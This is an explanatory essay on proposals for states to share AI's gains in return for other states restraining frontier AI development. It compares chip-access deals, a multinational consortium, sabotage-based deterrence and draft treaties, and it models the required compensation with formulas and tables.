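# Paying states to hold back on AI: benefit sharing in return for restraint

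## What would be shared, with whom, and in return for what?

Benefit sharing in return for restraint is a proposed bargain between states over artificial intelligence (AI). One state agrees not to build, or not to use, a type of AI it could otherwise pursue. Another state goes ahead and shares part of the gains, as money, access to the finished systems, or help with the technology. Supporters hope that states would then lose less by holding back, and that more would do so. The idea draws on arms control, where governments have traded civilian technology for limits on weapons, and on development policy, the field that has produced most earlier writing on sharing AI's benefits.

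Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) describes a case in which the US government decides that China must stop developing its most advanced AI while American work continues. Washington could offer aid, monitored access to American models, or defensive technology such as better protection against bioweapons. In exchange, China would halt a programme whose models are only around seven months behind American ones, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Once China stopped, that gap would grow, and China would depend on benefits from a government that had less and less to fear from it. Justen thinks China might expect the United States to keep the technology, break the deal and leave it with little in return. If relations were already bad, China might even prefer to attack American data centres first. The whole idea depends on whether a state can believe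 a promise to share benefits when the state making the promise is gaining power much faster than it is.

In this example, China is the restraining state and the United States is the paying state. The capability gap is the distance between them in AI. China's main threat if the payments stop is to return to AI development, which is called re-entry.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. The company now wants shared standards, so that developers who take more care do not fall behind those who take less. Governments have moved more slowly, and recent steps between the US and China do not limit what either country may build. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S.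 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The more a state expects to gain from AI, the more it would want in return for holding back, and predictions of those gains differ widely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that US growth will rise from about 2 percent a year to between 10 and 15 percent, which would double the economy every five to seven years. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a Korea Times commentary that quotes him, calls this an illusion. Manufacturing, law and banking, where its author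 expects AI to help, make up roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 percent.

### Two kinds of restraint

Restraint means a state's decision not to develop, or not to deploy, some class of AI that it could otherwise pursue. A state can develop AI without deploying it, and which of the two it gives up greatly affects how much it would need to be offered in return.

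A state can forgo developing dangerous AI systems and still use AI throughout its economy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted an agreement that would allow this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building AI for particular applications such as self-driving cars. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also bans work on superintelligence, and its preamble refers to preserving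 access to the benefits of other AI.

A state gives up much more by forgoing the use of AI in its economy than by forgoing only its development. If it kept AI out of its banks, factories and ministries, it would immediately lose gains from systems that already exist, and its firms would face foreign competitors that could still use AI. A payer would have to replace the whole gain to compensate it. A state that forgoes only development needs compensation only for the difference between the AI it may still use and the AI it would have had.

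That difference could still become large. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement forgoes beneficial capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list slower AI benefits among the drawbacks of a global halt. The cap is also tight. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both lie above it. (Better algorithms would let later models do more within the same cap, which is one reason the draft restricts research as well.)

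Scher and colleagues argue that once a developer has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments must control the running of models as well as their development. A bargain that at first left economic uses of AI alone might then have to restrict some of them, and the state holding back could reasonably ask for more in return.

The MIRI draft commits both the United States and China to a halt, so no country would earn frontier profits to share with those that stopped, though Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and shares knowledge by making all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies catch up. A bargain in which the payer continues and only the recipient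 stops is more lopsided, and the payments have to make up for that.

### What could be shared

AI's benefits will reach many countries through ordinary trade. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive spread from proactive sharing. Benefit sharing covers only proactive sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or money earned from AI. The fullest account is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It divides benefit sharing into three forms, according to the stage of production at which the sharing happens.

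- **Development resources** are the things a country needs to make AI: computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods. Several states could, for instance, pool their computing power and grant access to it, much as European states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN.
- **Access to systems** means use of models that someone else has built. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. A company could set its prices by region.
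- **Financial proceeds** are money from AI profits or from taxes on them. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2019, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of their profits above some very high threshold.

GovAI's report covers benefit sharing in general, but the three forms look rather different when the aim is restraint. Cash is the most flexible for the recipient and transfers no AI capability directly. Computing power can be used to do what the recipient has agreed not to do. Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between states and so tempts a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Renting out computing power through the cloud reduces this danger because the provider can check what customers are running and cut them off, though the recipient will know this too.

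Access has a different weakness as an inducement, which is that many states already have it. In January 2025 people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. None of the three was available in China, so an American offer of access would have given China something it could not get on the market.

Money and model access may not be enough for a state that is giving up a serious programme. Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly where it was, from power sharing, which shifts it towards the recipient. A say in how the leading state deploys its most powerful models would count as power sharing. A very large payment that the giver could never take back probably would too, though Justen admits that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction is still useful, because a gift that leaves the giver as strong as before is easy to offer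 but gives the recipient no extra protection.

Any of these things could be a conditional transfer or development aid, depending on its purpose. A conditional transfer is a payment or service that continues only while the recipient holds back on AI, whereas development aid is meant to make people in the recipient country better off. If a block of cloud computing raised incomes but left the recipient's AI policy unchanged, it would succeed as aid and fail as a conditional transfer. Aid also goes where need is greatest, while conditional transfers go to the states whose restraint matters most.

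Sharing AI benefits to help a country develop can conflict with sharing them to secure its restraint. A short summary of GovAI's report, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis), lists making benefits conditional on common governance frameworks among the geopolitical motives for sharing. The full report warns that conditions such as a ban on developing competing models could keep a recipient from building its own technology. That is a serious drawback if the aim is development, but such a ban is the purpose of a deal that trades benefits for restraint.

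### Who would receive it

A close rival could plausibly reach the frontier alone, and soon. For the United States, only China currently fits this description. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Restraint by a close rival would change the course of AI more than anyone else's, but the rival would also give up more. A paying government would find this recipient the hardest to defend to its voters, because anything that strengthens a rival now may help it in a later dispute.

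Capable middle powers have money, skilled people and some AI industry, but they trail the two leaders by a wide margin. As of January 2025, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were home to companies with frontier ambitions, according to Dennis and colleagues. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" pool data, computing infrastructure and research to reach the frontier together and perhaps pass it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology, and an essay from Forethought, a research group, does not recommend that they try. If these doubts are right, a middle power that abstains gives up only a small chance of reaching the frontier, and the payment could be modest. Some of these states can also offer help with export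 controls. The United States has needed the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to control exports of AI chips. That help is valuable, but it is a supply-chain service rather than restraint in a state's own AI work.

Most countries have no prospect of building frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that only 37 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Paying such a country not to train a frontier model would buy nothing, since it was never going to train one. A payer might still want it to adopt safety rules, or to keep others from building unmonitored data centres on its territory. Most writing on benefit sharing focuses on these countries, and the moral case for sharing is strongest for them, but the case for paying for restraint applies mainly to China and, less strongly, to a handful of middle powers.

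### Why both sides might want the deal and still not get it

A software firm might offer a yearly payment to a departing engineer who could start a competitor, on the condition that she stay out of the business. If no court would enforce the agreement, she and the firm would be in roughly the position of states.

Her reservation value is the profit she expects from her own company if she refuses, allowing for the chance that it fails, and she has no reason to accept less. For a state, the reservation value includes the wealth and security it might gain from its own AI programme, the odds of success, and the danger of the attempt. Beliefs about that danger can change the value a great deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest when the expected harm from losing control of superintelligence outweighs the benefits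 of getting there first. A state that believes this might stop for little or no payment if its rival stopped too. Payment is a poor substitute for the rival's restraint, because it hardly makes the state safer if the rival continues to risk catastrophe. The best reply is Justen's suggestion that a secure lead would give the front-runner time for safety work, but this requires trusting the front-runner to use the time well.

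An agreement is self-enforcing when each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The firm has good reason to pay the engineer as long as she could still open her company next month, and she has good reason to stay away as long as the money exceeds her expected profits. States have other reasons to keep their word. In the agreements Finke considers, where no signatory can switch off another's AI development, the main reason is that cheating damages a state's reputation. Finke adds that reputation is worth most if countries with advanced AI keep trading with countries without it, which is uncertain. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. In a bargain where one side keeps building AI, that side's only constraint may be its duty to pay.

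After five years, the engineer's knowledge is out of date, the firm has grown, and she could no longer compete with it, so the firm can stop paying her. If she sees this coming, she will turn down the offer and start her company, even though both she and the firm would have been better off with the deal. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nobody can prevent that. A state that stops developing AI is in the engineer's position, and its skills may go out of date much faster than hers.

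## Which proposals tie a share of AI's gains to restraint?

Few of the published proposals involve one state paying another to stop developing AI. Most would require less, usually safety rules for large AI projects, and would offer advanced chips or access to finished models instead of money. Others would have every country stop at once, which leaves no front-runner to pay anyone. The risk that the payer will abandon the deal as it grows therefore varies widely between designs. It is greatest in the kind Justen describes, where the United States continues while China stops.

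### Chips in return for safety rules

Cullen O'Keefe named his 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" after Atoms for Peace, the American offer of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities. Its members would share AI's benefits to offset the burden of that regulation, in the hope that more countries would accept it.

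Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how access to chips could reward a state for following such rules. He proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement among the countries that produce the most advanced chips. The agency is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use civilian nuclear technology. The chips agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

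A country that wanted those chips would first have to require its developers to assess the risks of a very large training run before starting it, protect the model from theft, let outside experts test it, and report how they used their data centres. The agency would check that the country enforced these rules, and chip-producing countries would sell it advanced chips in large quantities only while it did so. Belfield expects compliance to cost developers only a small fraction of what they spend on development, so the reward for joining would not have to be very large.

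Chips suit this purpose because a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. New generations arrive so quickly that a developer has to keep buying to stay at the frontier. Supply is also concentrated. Many steps in making these chips depend on a single company, whereas each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Suppliers might even have some control over chips they had already sold. Belfield describes a component that would need regular outside approval, without which the chip would slow down or stop working.

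Under this agreement, buyers pay for their own chips, so no state pays another. The promise to supply chips is easier to believe than a promise of yearly grants, because exporters lose revenue if they cut off a customer that has kept the rules. But the restraint is slight, since a compliant state could still train frontier models. The chips would help it do so, which makes them a poor reward for a state that has agreed to stop such training altogether.

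Belfield also expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of US-Chinese hostility, China's objections to export controls and fears of espionage. It would then lack the country whose restraint matters most. Belfield thinks these institutions may take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA agreed its model inspection rules only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. A rival whose models are months behind the leader's will decide whether to race long before such an agency is ready.

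### A single project for everyone

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out a plan that would require much more of states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The consortium would be the only organisation in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The paper suggests prohibiting training runs above 10^24 computing operations, the same limit as in MIRI's draft agreement. Governments would order cloud providers to block larger runs and would verify one another's enforcement. They would also withhold advanced chips, and the means of making them, from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue.

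Members would share what the consortium produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific discoveries, perhaps including new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If researchers later built general-purpose systems and could show they were safe, member states would deploy them and divide the profits equitably. The proposal contains no formula for dividing them.

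Since all national programmes stop, no member can widen its lead in capability while the others wait for their money. A widening lead causes the commitment problem between a front-runner and a rival. A similar gap could still open inside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require admitting many states to the ban but far fewer to the most advanced research. They also want reviewers to vet findings before anyone shares them, even with member countries. A state with no scientists in the laboratory would have closed its own programme and would depend on the states that had some there. The proposal mentions Singapore as a neutral host, which might reassure such a state a little.

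Members would also give up their programmes long before most of the benefits arrived. The largest gains would have to wait for safe general-purpose systems, and the consortium would stop building if it could not show that its models were safe. The ban would probably tighten in the meantime, because Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit on training runs as better algorithms made smaller runs more powerful. A member could give up more each year and receive only scientific findings in return. Their paper does not discuss how to persuade governments to accept this.

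Belfield's version of a joint project would be an American-led partnership with allies and companies. Allies would contribute money, energy, skilled people and parts of the chip supply chain in return for access to the models. Chipmakers could sell their newest products to the partnership first, so other projects would gradually join or fall behind. Belfield thinks the United States would probably consult its partners but make the final decisions and keep the largest share of the benefits.

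The allies' main protection would be their ability to leave and take their resources with them. Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do this, since they rely on American defence against China. He also points to Britain and Canada, which gave research and some scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. After the war, when they had already made their contribution and lost much of their bargaining power, the United States denied them access to the weapon.

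### Paying a rival to stop

Justen's proposal, in which the United States would pay other countries, comes closest to a purchase of restraint. The United States could use the payments to bring countries into a coalition on safe AI, much as in O'Keefe's plan, or to secure its own lead. China would have to end certain high-risk work and promise not to steal the files that contain trained American models. Washington might also offer Taiwan money and more military protection in return for a secure supply of chips and tougher controls on America's competitors.

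Justen's list of possible benefits includes cash, electricity grids, disaster insurance, missile defence and a role in testing American models. Much of the detail concerns how the United States could share AI without losing its lead. It could offer models one to three generations behind its best, or models that work only in a field such as healthcare. It could monitor how people used the models and limit how fast the models ran. It could also keep the models on its own computers, which would let it withdraw them at any time.

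These limits protect the United States, but most of them also make the offer less valuable to China. The power to withdraw access is the most serious limit, because China could lose the benefit overnight after its own programme had fallen years behind. A new electricity grid would be much harder to take back, as would cash already paid, though China would still have to trust the United States to make the next year's payment.

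Justen's plan for a front-runner to compensate its closest rival depends on the rival believing the front-runner's promise. To make the promise more believable, Justen suggests agreeing on penalties in advance, such as sanctions or the loss of resources that a third party holds until both sides have kept their word. China could also halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal. But Justen thinks a state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to break any commitment without consequences, and treats the solution to that problem as outside the proposal's scope.

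### Countries with little to give up

Other proposals focus on countries that might otherwise miss out on AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would help poorer societies obtain and use advanced models. The paper compares it to Gavi, an international vaccine partnership, and to the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank.

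Ho and colleagues treat restraint only as a possible side effect of sharing access to AI. They suggest, "more speculatively", that sharing could encourage states to join a system of rules. A separate organisation would set those rules, and Ho and colleagues list persuading states to take part among its main difficulties. Unless access depended on compliance, a government could use the Collaborative's models and ignore the rules. The Collaborative might also have to withhold its most useful models, because people could use them to cause harm.

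Access also loses value over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, if matching a model would cost a country $100 million today, it would cost about $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. A payer that offered access as a reward would have to keep supplying better models, and the recipient would have to trust the payer each time.

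*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, connects sharing and restraint more directly. It combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, and it defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". It focuses mainly on Global Majority countries, which include most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Few of these countries have a frontier programme to close, so for them non-proliferation would probably mean keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading along with useful technology. That could prevent serious harm, but it would do little to slow a race between the leaders.

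Poorer countries may have other things to trade. Belfield thinks agreements under the Convention on Biological Diversity can be read as deals in which poorer countries receive a share of benefits in return for genetic resources or biosafety measures. The data that companies use to train AI might play the same role as genetic resources. Rich countries also have a reason to pay for safeguards in poor countries, because misuse of AI there could harm rich countries too. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power this would give poorer states.

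### Restraint through denial and threats

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that great powers would hold back voluntarily. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that states would break a treaty not backed by the threat of force. They expect great powers to restrain one another through sabotage. A state that raced for dominance in AI could expect spying, then covert interference with its training runs, then open cyberattacks and possibly strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

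The strategy also has a non-proliferation pillar aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track the chips and require features that could disable any that were smuggled. Companies would guard their models against theft and check the identity of customers who wanted help with hazardous biology. Great powers already share an interest in keeping these capabilities from terrorists, so nobody would need to pay them to cooperate.

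The same work contains an objection to paying for a secure American lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would act against an American project to build superintelligence, because the project would endanger China both if it succeeded and if the United States lost control of it. The payments in Justen's deal would not remove either danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues include benefit sharing between states only at the end of their strategy. Once AI has made the great powers richer and relations have improved, those countries could develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing". Hendrycks and colleagues write more about sharing wealth within a country. They warn that a government could later withhold money it had promised its citizens, and they would prefer to give each person a key to a portion of computing power that nobody else could activate.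 They do not extend the idea to states, but a state that relied on yearly payments for its restraint would have the same worry. A similar key would give it computing power that the payer could not use without its consent.

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 also relies on denial and force, though it starts with a halt by both leaders. The closest it comes to compensation is offering security and infrastructure to reluctant states. Scher and colleagues would back this offer with economic sanctions and visa bans, and would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement. If a state still pursued superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the work. The inducements might satisfy a state with modest ambitions in AI, but a serious contender would probably want more. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the risks better, so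 their plan depends less on large rewards.

Such a halt would strengthen middle powers' bargaining position. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. That country's restraint matters little while the leaders keep developing AI, but once they had stopped, the agreement would depend on it, and the country could ask for much more in return.

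The table compares the terms of five of these designs.

| Proposal | Who provides the benefits | What other states give up | What they receive | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Chip-producing states | Frontier training outside agreed safety rules | Permission to buy advanced chips | Sales stop until the state complies |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | A joint consortium | All advanced AI development of their own | Scientific results, and later a share of profits | Loss of access to advanced chips |
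| Strategic benefit sharing (Justen) | The United States | High-risk frontier work, in China's case | Money, monitored models, defensive technology | Sanctions or loss of resources in escrow |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Nobody, during the stand-off | Attempts at AI dominance | Freedom from sabotage | Sabotage, up to strikes on data centres |
| MIRI's draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | Security, and infrastructure for permitted uses | Sanctions, then disruption of the work |

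### What governments offer so far

Official plans to spread AI's benefits have had purposes other than restraint. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion AI fund without asking for restraint in return. The sum is also small compared with the cost of frontier work. Belfield estimated that a computing cluster for models of the GPT-5 generation costs between $1 billion and $10 billion, so the fund might pay for one.

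France has promoted similar ideas. Anne Bouverot, who headed the AI summit held there in 2025, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. She also called for a World AI Organization to set binding standards. Belfield lists these as separate initiatives, with no requirement to follow the standards in order to receive the money.

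The United States and China both promote their AI abroad, mainly to win customers and influence, but neither effort pays other governments to forgo frontier AI programmes of their own. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same month and has presented its work on AI as help for developing countries. A government that buys American chips or accepts Chinese training may come to depend on the supplier.

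The United States tries to hold China back with export controls but offers it nothing in exchange. When Belfield wrote in 2024, China could not regain access to the most advanced chips by adopting safety rules, but his proposed agreement would have made that possible.

Recent ideas for slowing frontier AI development, such as OpenAI's shared standards and the new dialogue between the United States and China, rely on reassurances other than a share of AI's gains. The public research in the AI Futures Project's scenario would be a benefit, but it would reach countries with no frontier programme as easily as those that gave one up, so it works poorly as a reward for restraint.

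### Would sharing entrench the leaders?

Critics can object that these bargains would permanently leave the ability to build advanced AI with today's leaders, while everyone else received the products those leaders chose to share. Belfield expects his agreement to face a long-standing complaint about the NPT, that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large chip importers that might resent new limits.

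He replies that chip controls already affect the whole world and have support from both American parties, and that an agreement would at least let a country regain access by meeting known conditions. This argument is reasonable for a country that American controls have already cut off, but weaker for one that can buy chips freely now and might lose that access under the agreement. It also starts from an embargo that the leaders themselves imposed, so it can show that the deal improves on current policy but not that the deal is fair.

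Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a handful of companies now make the important decisions about AI, while countries with no say may suffer some of the worst damage. Their proposal, MAGIC, would give those countries influence over development and a share in the results. It is unclear how much influence they would have, because security measures may keep most members out of the research.

The objection matters less for countries with no prospect of building frontier AI. They would depend on foreign models even without a deal, so free or cheaper access would leave them better off. China and the more ambitious middle powers, however, would give up a real chance to close the gap. Justen favours benefits that would let the United States keep its lead, so if the aim is to secure that lead, entrenchment is intended. The defence is Justen's point that a secure lead leaves time for safety work.

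China would have to accept lasting weakness in return for caution that it might be unable to verify. Justen thinks a sacrifice this large may require power sharing, which could also help prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Giving China a real vote on how the most advanced American models are used would answer much of the criticism, but the United States would have to give up some of the control it was paying to secure.

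## How much would a restraining state have to be paid?

Holding back on AI costs a state little at first and more each year, because growth compounds. A payment that satisfied the state in the first year could be far too small by the tenth. The simplest case to calculate is full compensation, in which the paying state pays the whole difference between what the restraining state produces and what it would have produced with AI.

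### Replacing lost growth

Suppose the payer produces 100 units of output a year and the restraining state produces r times as much, so that r is 1 for a state of equal size and 0.05 for one a twentieth as large. With AI, the payer's economy grows at a rate g_A. The restraining state grows at a slower rate, g_R, but would have matched g_A if it had adopted AI too. After T years the payer produces 100 × (1 + g_A)^T. The restraining state produces 100r × (1 + g_R)^T, when it could have produced 100r × (1 + g_A)^T. The difference between those last two amounts is its loss. Dividing the loss by the payer's output gives the share the payer would have to hand over that year:

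share = r × [1 − ((1 + g_R) / (1 + g_A))^T]

If an economy grows 20 percent a year with AI and 2 percent without it, then over ten years a payer that uses AI grows from 100 units of output to 619, while a state of equal size that holds back grows to 122. Making up the difference would take 497 units, or about 80 percent of the payer's output. A state one-twentieth of the payer's size would need about 4 percent. States that together are more than about 1.25 times the payer's size would need more than everything it produces. These growth rates are only illustrative, and 20 percent is far above what most economists expect.

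A payer would refuse well before that point. Its own gain from AI is also 497 units, so fully compensating a state of equal size would use up that gain and leave the payer with 122, the same as it would have had without AI. The restraining state would have 619. Full compensation is always r times the payer's gain, so the payer comes out ahead only if the restraining states combined are smaller than it is.

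Even 4 percent is a great deal of money. The American economy produces about $31 trillion a year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. If it grew 20 percent a year, full compensation for a country with an economy one-twentieth the size would cost about $280 billion in the first year and $7.7 trillion in the tenth. Few rich countries meet even the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

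The payment depends heavily on how much AI would add to economic growth, which economists dispute. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. Forecasters disagree about whether AI can do work that has no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a patient. They also disagree about how much regulation and institutions will slow its use, and whether it can produce new ideas as well as goods. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has described scenarios with growth of 18 percent.

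*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in each group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year. The economists forecast growth of only 3.5 percent even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

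The table applies the formula to several of these rates, with 2 percent as the growth rate under restraint.

| Annual growth with AI | Share owed to an equal in year ten | Share owed to a state one-twentieth the size |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07 percent (Acemoglu's estimate) | 0.7 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 3.5 percent (surveyed economists, rapid AI progress) | 14 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 10 percent (the lower end of Amodei's prediction) | 53 percent | 2.7 percent |
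| 18 percent (Korinek's scenario) | 77 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 20 percent (the worked example) | 80 percent | 4 percent |

Even with better knowledge of AI's abilities, two governments could agree on how capable the models were and still disagree widely about the price of restraint. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

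### What the state could expect on its own

Full compensation assumes that the restraining state would certainly have kept up with the payer. But its AI programme might fail, so its reservation value, or what it expects without a deal, is lower. Suppose a state of the payer's size thinks it has a 30 percent chance of matching the payer on its own and would otherwise grow at 2 percent. Its expected loss from restraint is 30 percent of 497 units, or 149. It therefore needs about 24 percent of the payer's output, rather than the 80 percent needed for full compensation. With the same chance, a state one-twentieth of the payer's size would need 1.2 percent, though few states that small have that chance.

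A cautious government might accept less than 149 units, because it would be swapping a gamble for a steady income and saving the cost of its programme. But it also has to consider whether the payer will keep paying. If the government thought it had only a 50 percent chance of receiving the money in year ten, the payer would have to promise twice as much, or 48 percent of its output.

The payer can also lower the price by making refusal less attractive. If controls on chip exports cut the state's chance of success from 30 percent to 10 percent, the price would fall from 24 percent of the payer's output to 8 percent. But a state that has just faced such controls has less reason to trust the payer's promises.

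If both states stopped, the lagging state might even pay the leading one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how controls built into AI chips could support treaties, points out that the leading state would give up its better chance of winning the race, so the lagging state could offer it concessions to join an agreement. The study also finds that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might do better to join anyway, because racing could end in catastrophe.

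### The discount for shared danger

The risk of catastrophe also lowers the price in a one-sided deal if the restraining state makes the world safer by stopping. Suppose its entry into the race would add a 15 percent chance of a disaster that left both countries with nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses this figure for the risk of catastrophe from racing, drawing on surveys of AI researchers. Without this danger, an equal that refused the deal could expect 271 units in year ten, with 122 from ordinary growth and 149 from its chance of success with AI. The danger reduces the total to 230. Since the state would have 122 under restraint anyway, the payment it needs falls from 149 units to 108, or about 17.5 percent of the payer's output.

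The only harm from a catastrophe included in that figure is the loss of a year's output. A government would presumably consider a catastrophe much worse than that. If it counted the安catastrophe as a further loss of about 720 units, somewhat more than the payer's entire output that year, it would hold back without being paid.

Danger also raises the amount the payer is willing to offer. To remove a 15 percent chance of losing everything, the payer would pay up to 15 percent of its output. This is slightly less than the 17.5 percent the other state needs, so a deal would fail if both cared only about output. If both counted catastrophe as even 60 units worse than the lost output, the payer would be willing to offer enough for the other state to accept.

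The discount is largest if the payer uses its lead to work on safety, and there is none if the payer's own project would be just as dangerous whatever the other state did.

Sharing the gains can itself make racing less attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. The winner's advantage ranges from zero to one, where one means the winner takes everything. As this advantage shrinks, a smaller fear of catastrophe is enough to make pausing worthwhile. A transfer from winner to loser should have a similar effect, though the model does not include payments.

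*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a division of the prize. When the winner keeps nearly everything, each side has a reason to deploy powerful AI too early, for fear of coming second. An equal split removes that reason entirely, but in the worked example, dividing the two countries' combined output equally would cost the payer about 40 percent of its own output.

### What trade already provides

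A state that stops developing frontier AI may still benefit from other countries' AI through ordinary trade. Forethought's essay on middle powers gives two reasons to expect large gains. Companies that produce a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of the value it creates, and competition between AI developers could push their prices down. AI also needs factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands to be useful. Most of these are outside the United States, and those who provide them could collect much of the gain.

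If trade raised the restraining state's annual growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, its output would reach 259 units after ten years without any payment. Full compensation for a state equal to the payer would then fall from 80 percent of the payer's output to 58 percent. If that state had a 30 percent chance of succeeding on its own, the price would fall from 24 percent to about 17 percent.

Some of this spread is already happening. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, a free model from Meta, hundreds of millions of times. They also calculate that moderate use of a leading paid model cost about $18 a month in early 2025, which is 9 percent of India's monthly output per person, though prices were falling quickly.

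The state keeps these gains only if the agreement lets it use AI, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. Even then, trade might provide much less than the optimistic case suggests. In one future described in the same Forethought essay, the United States produces 99 percent of world output. Factories and workers elsewhere would then capture very little of the gain, and the price of restraint would be close to the original 24 percent.

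### A fixed sum, a share of output or a share of profits

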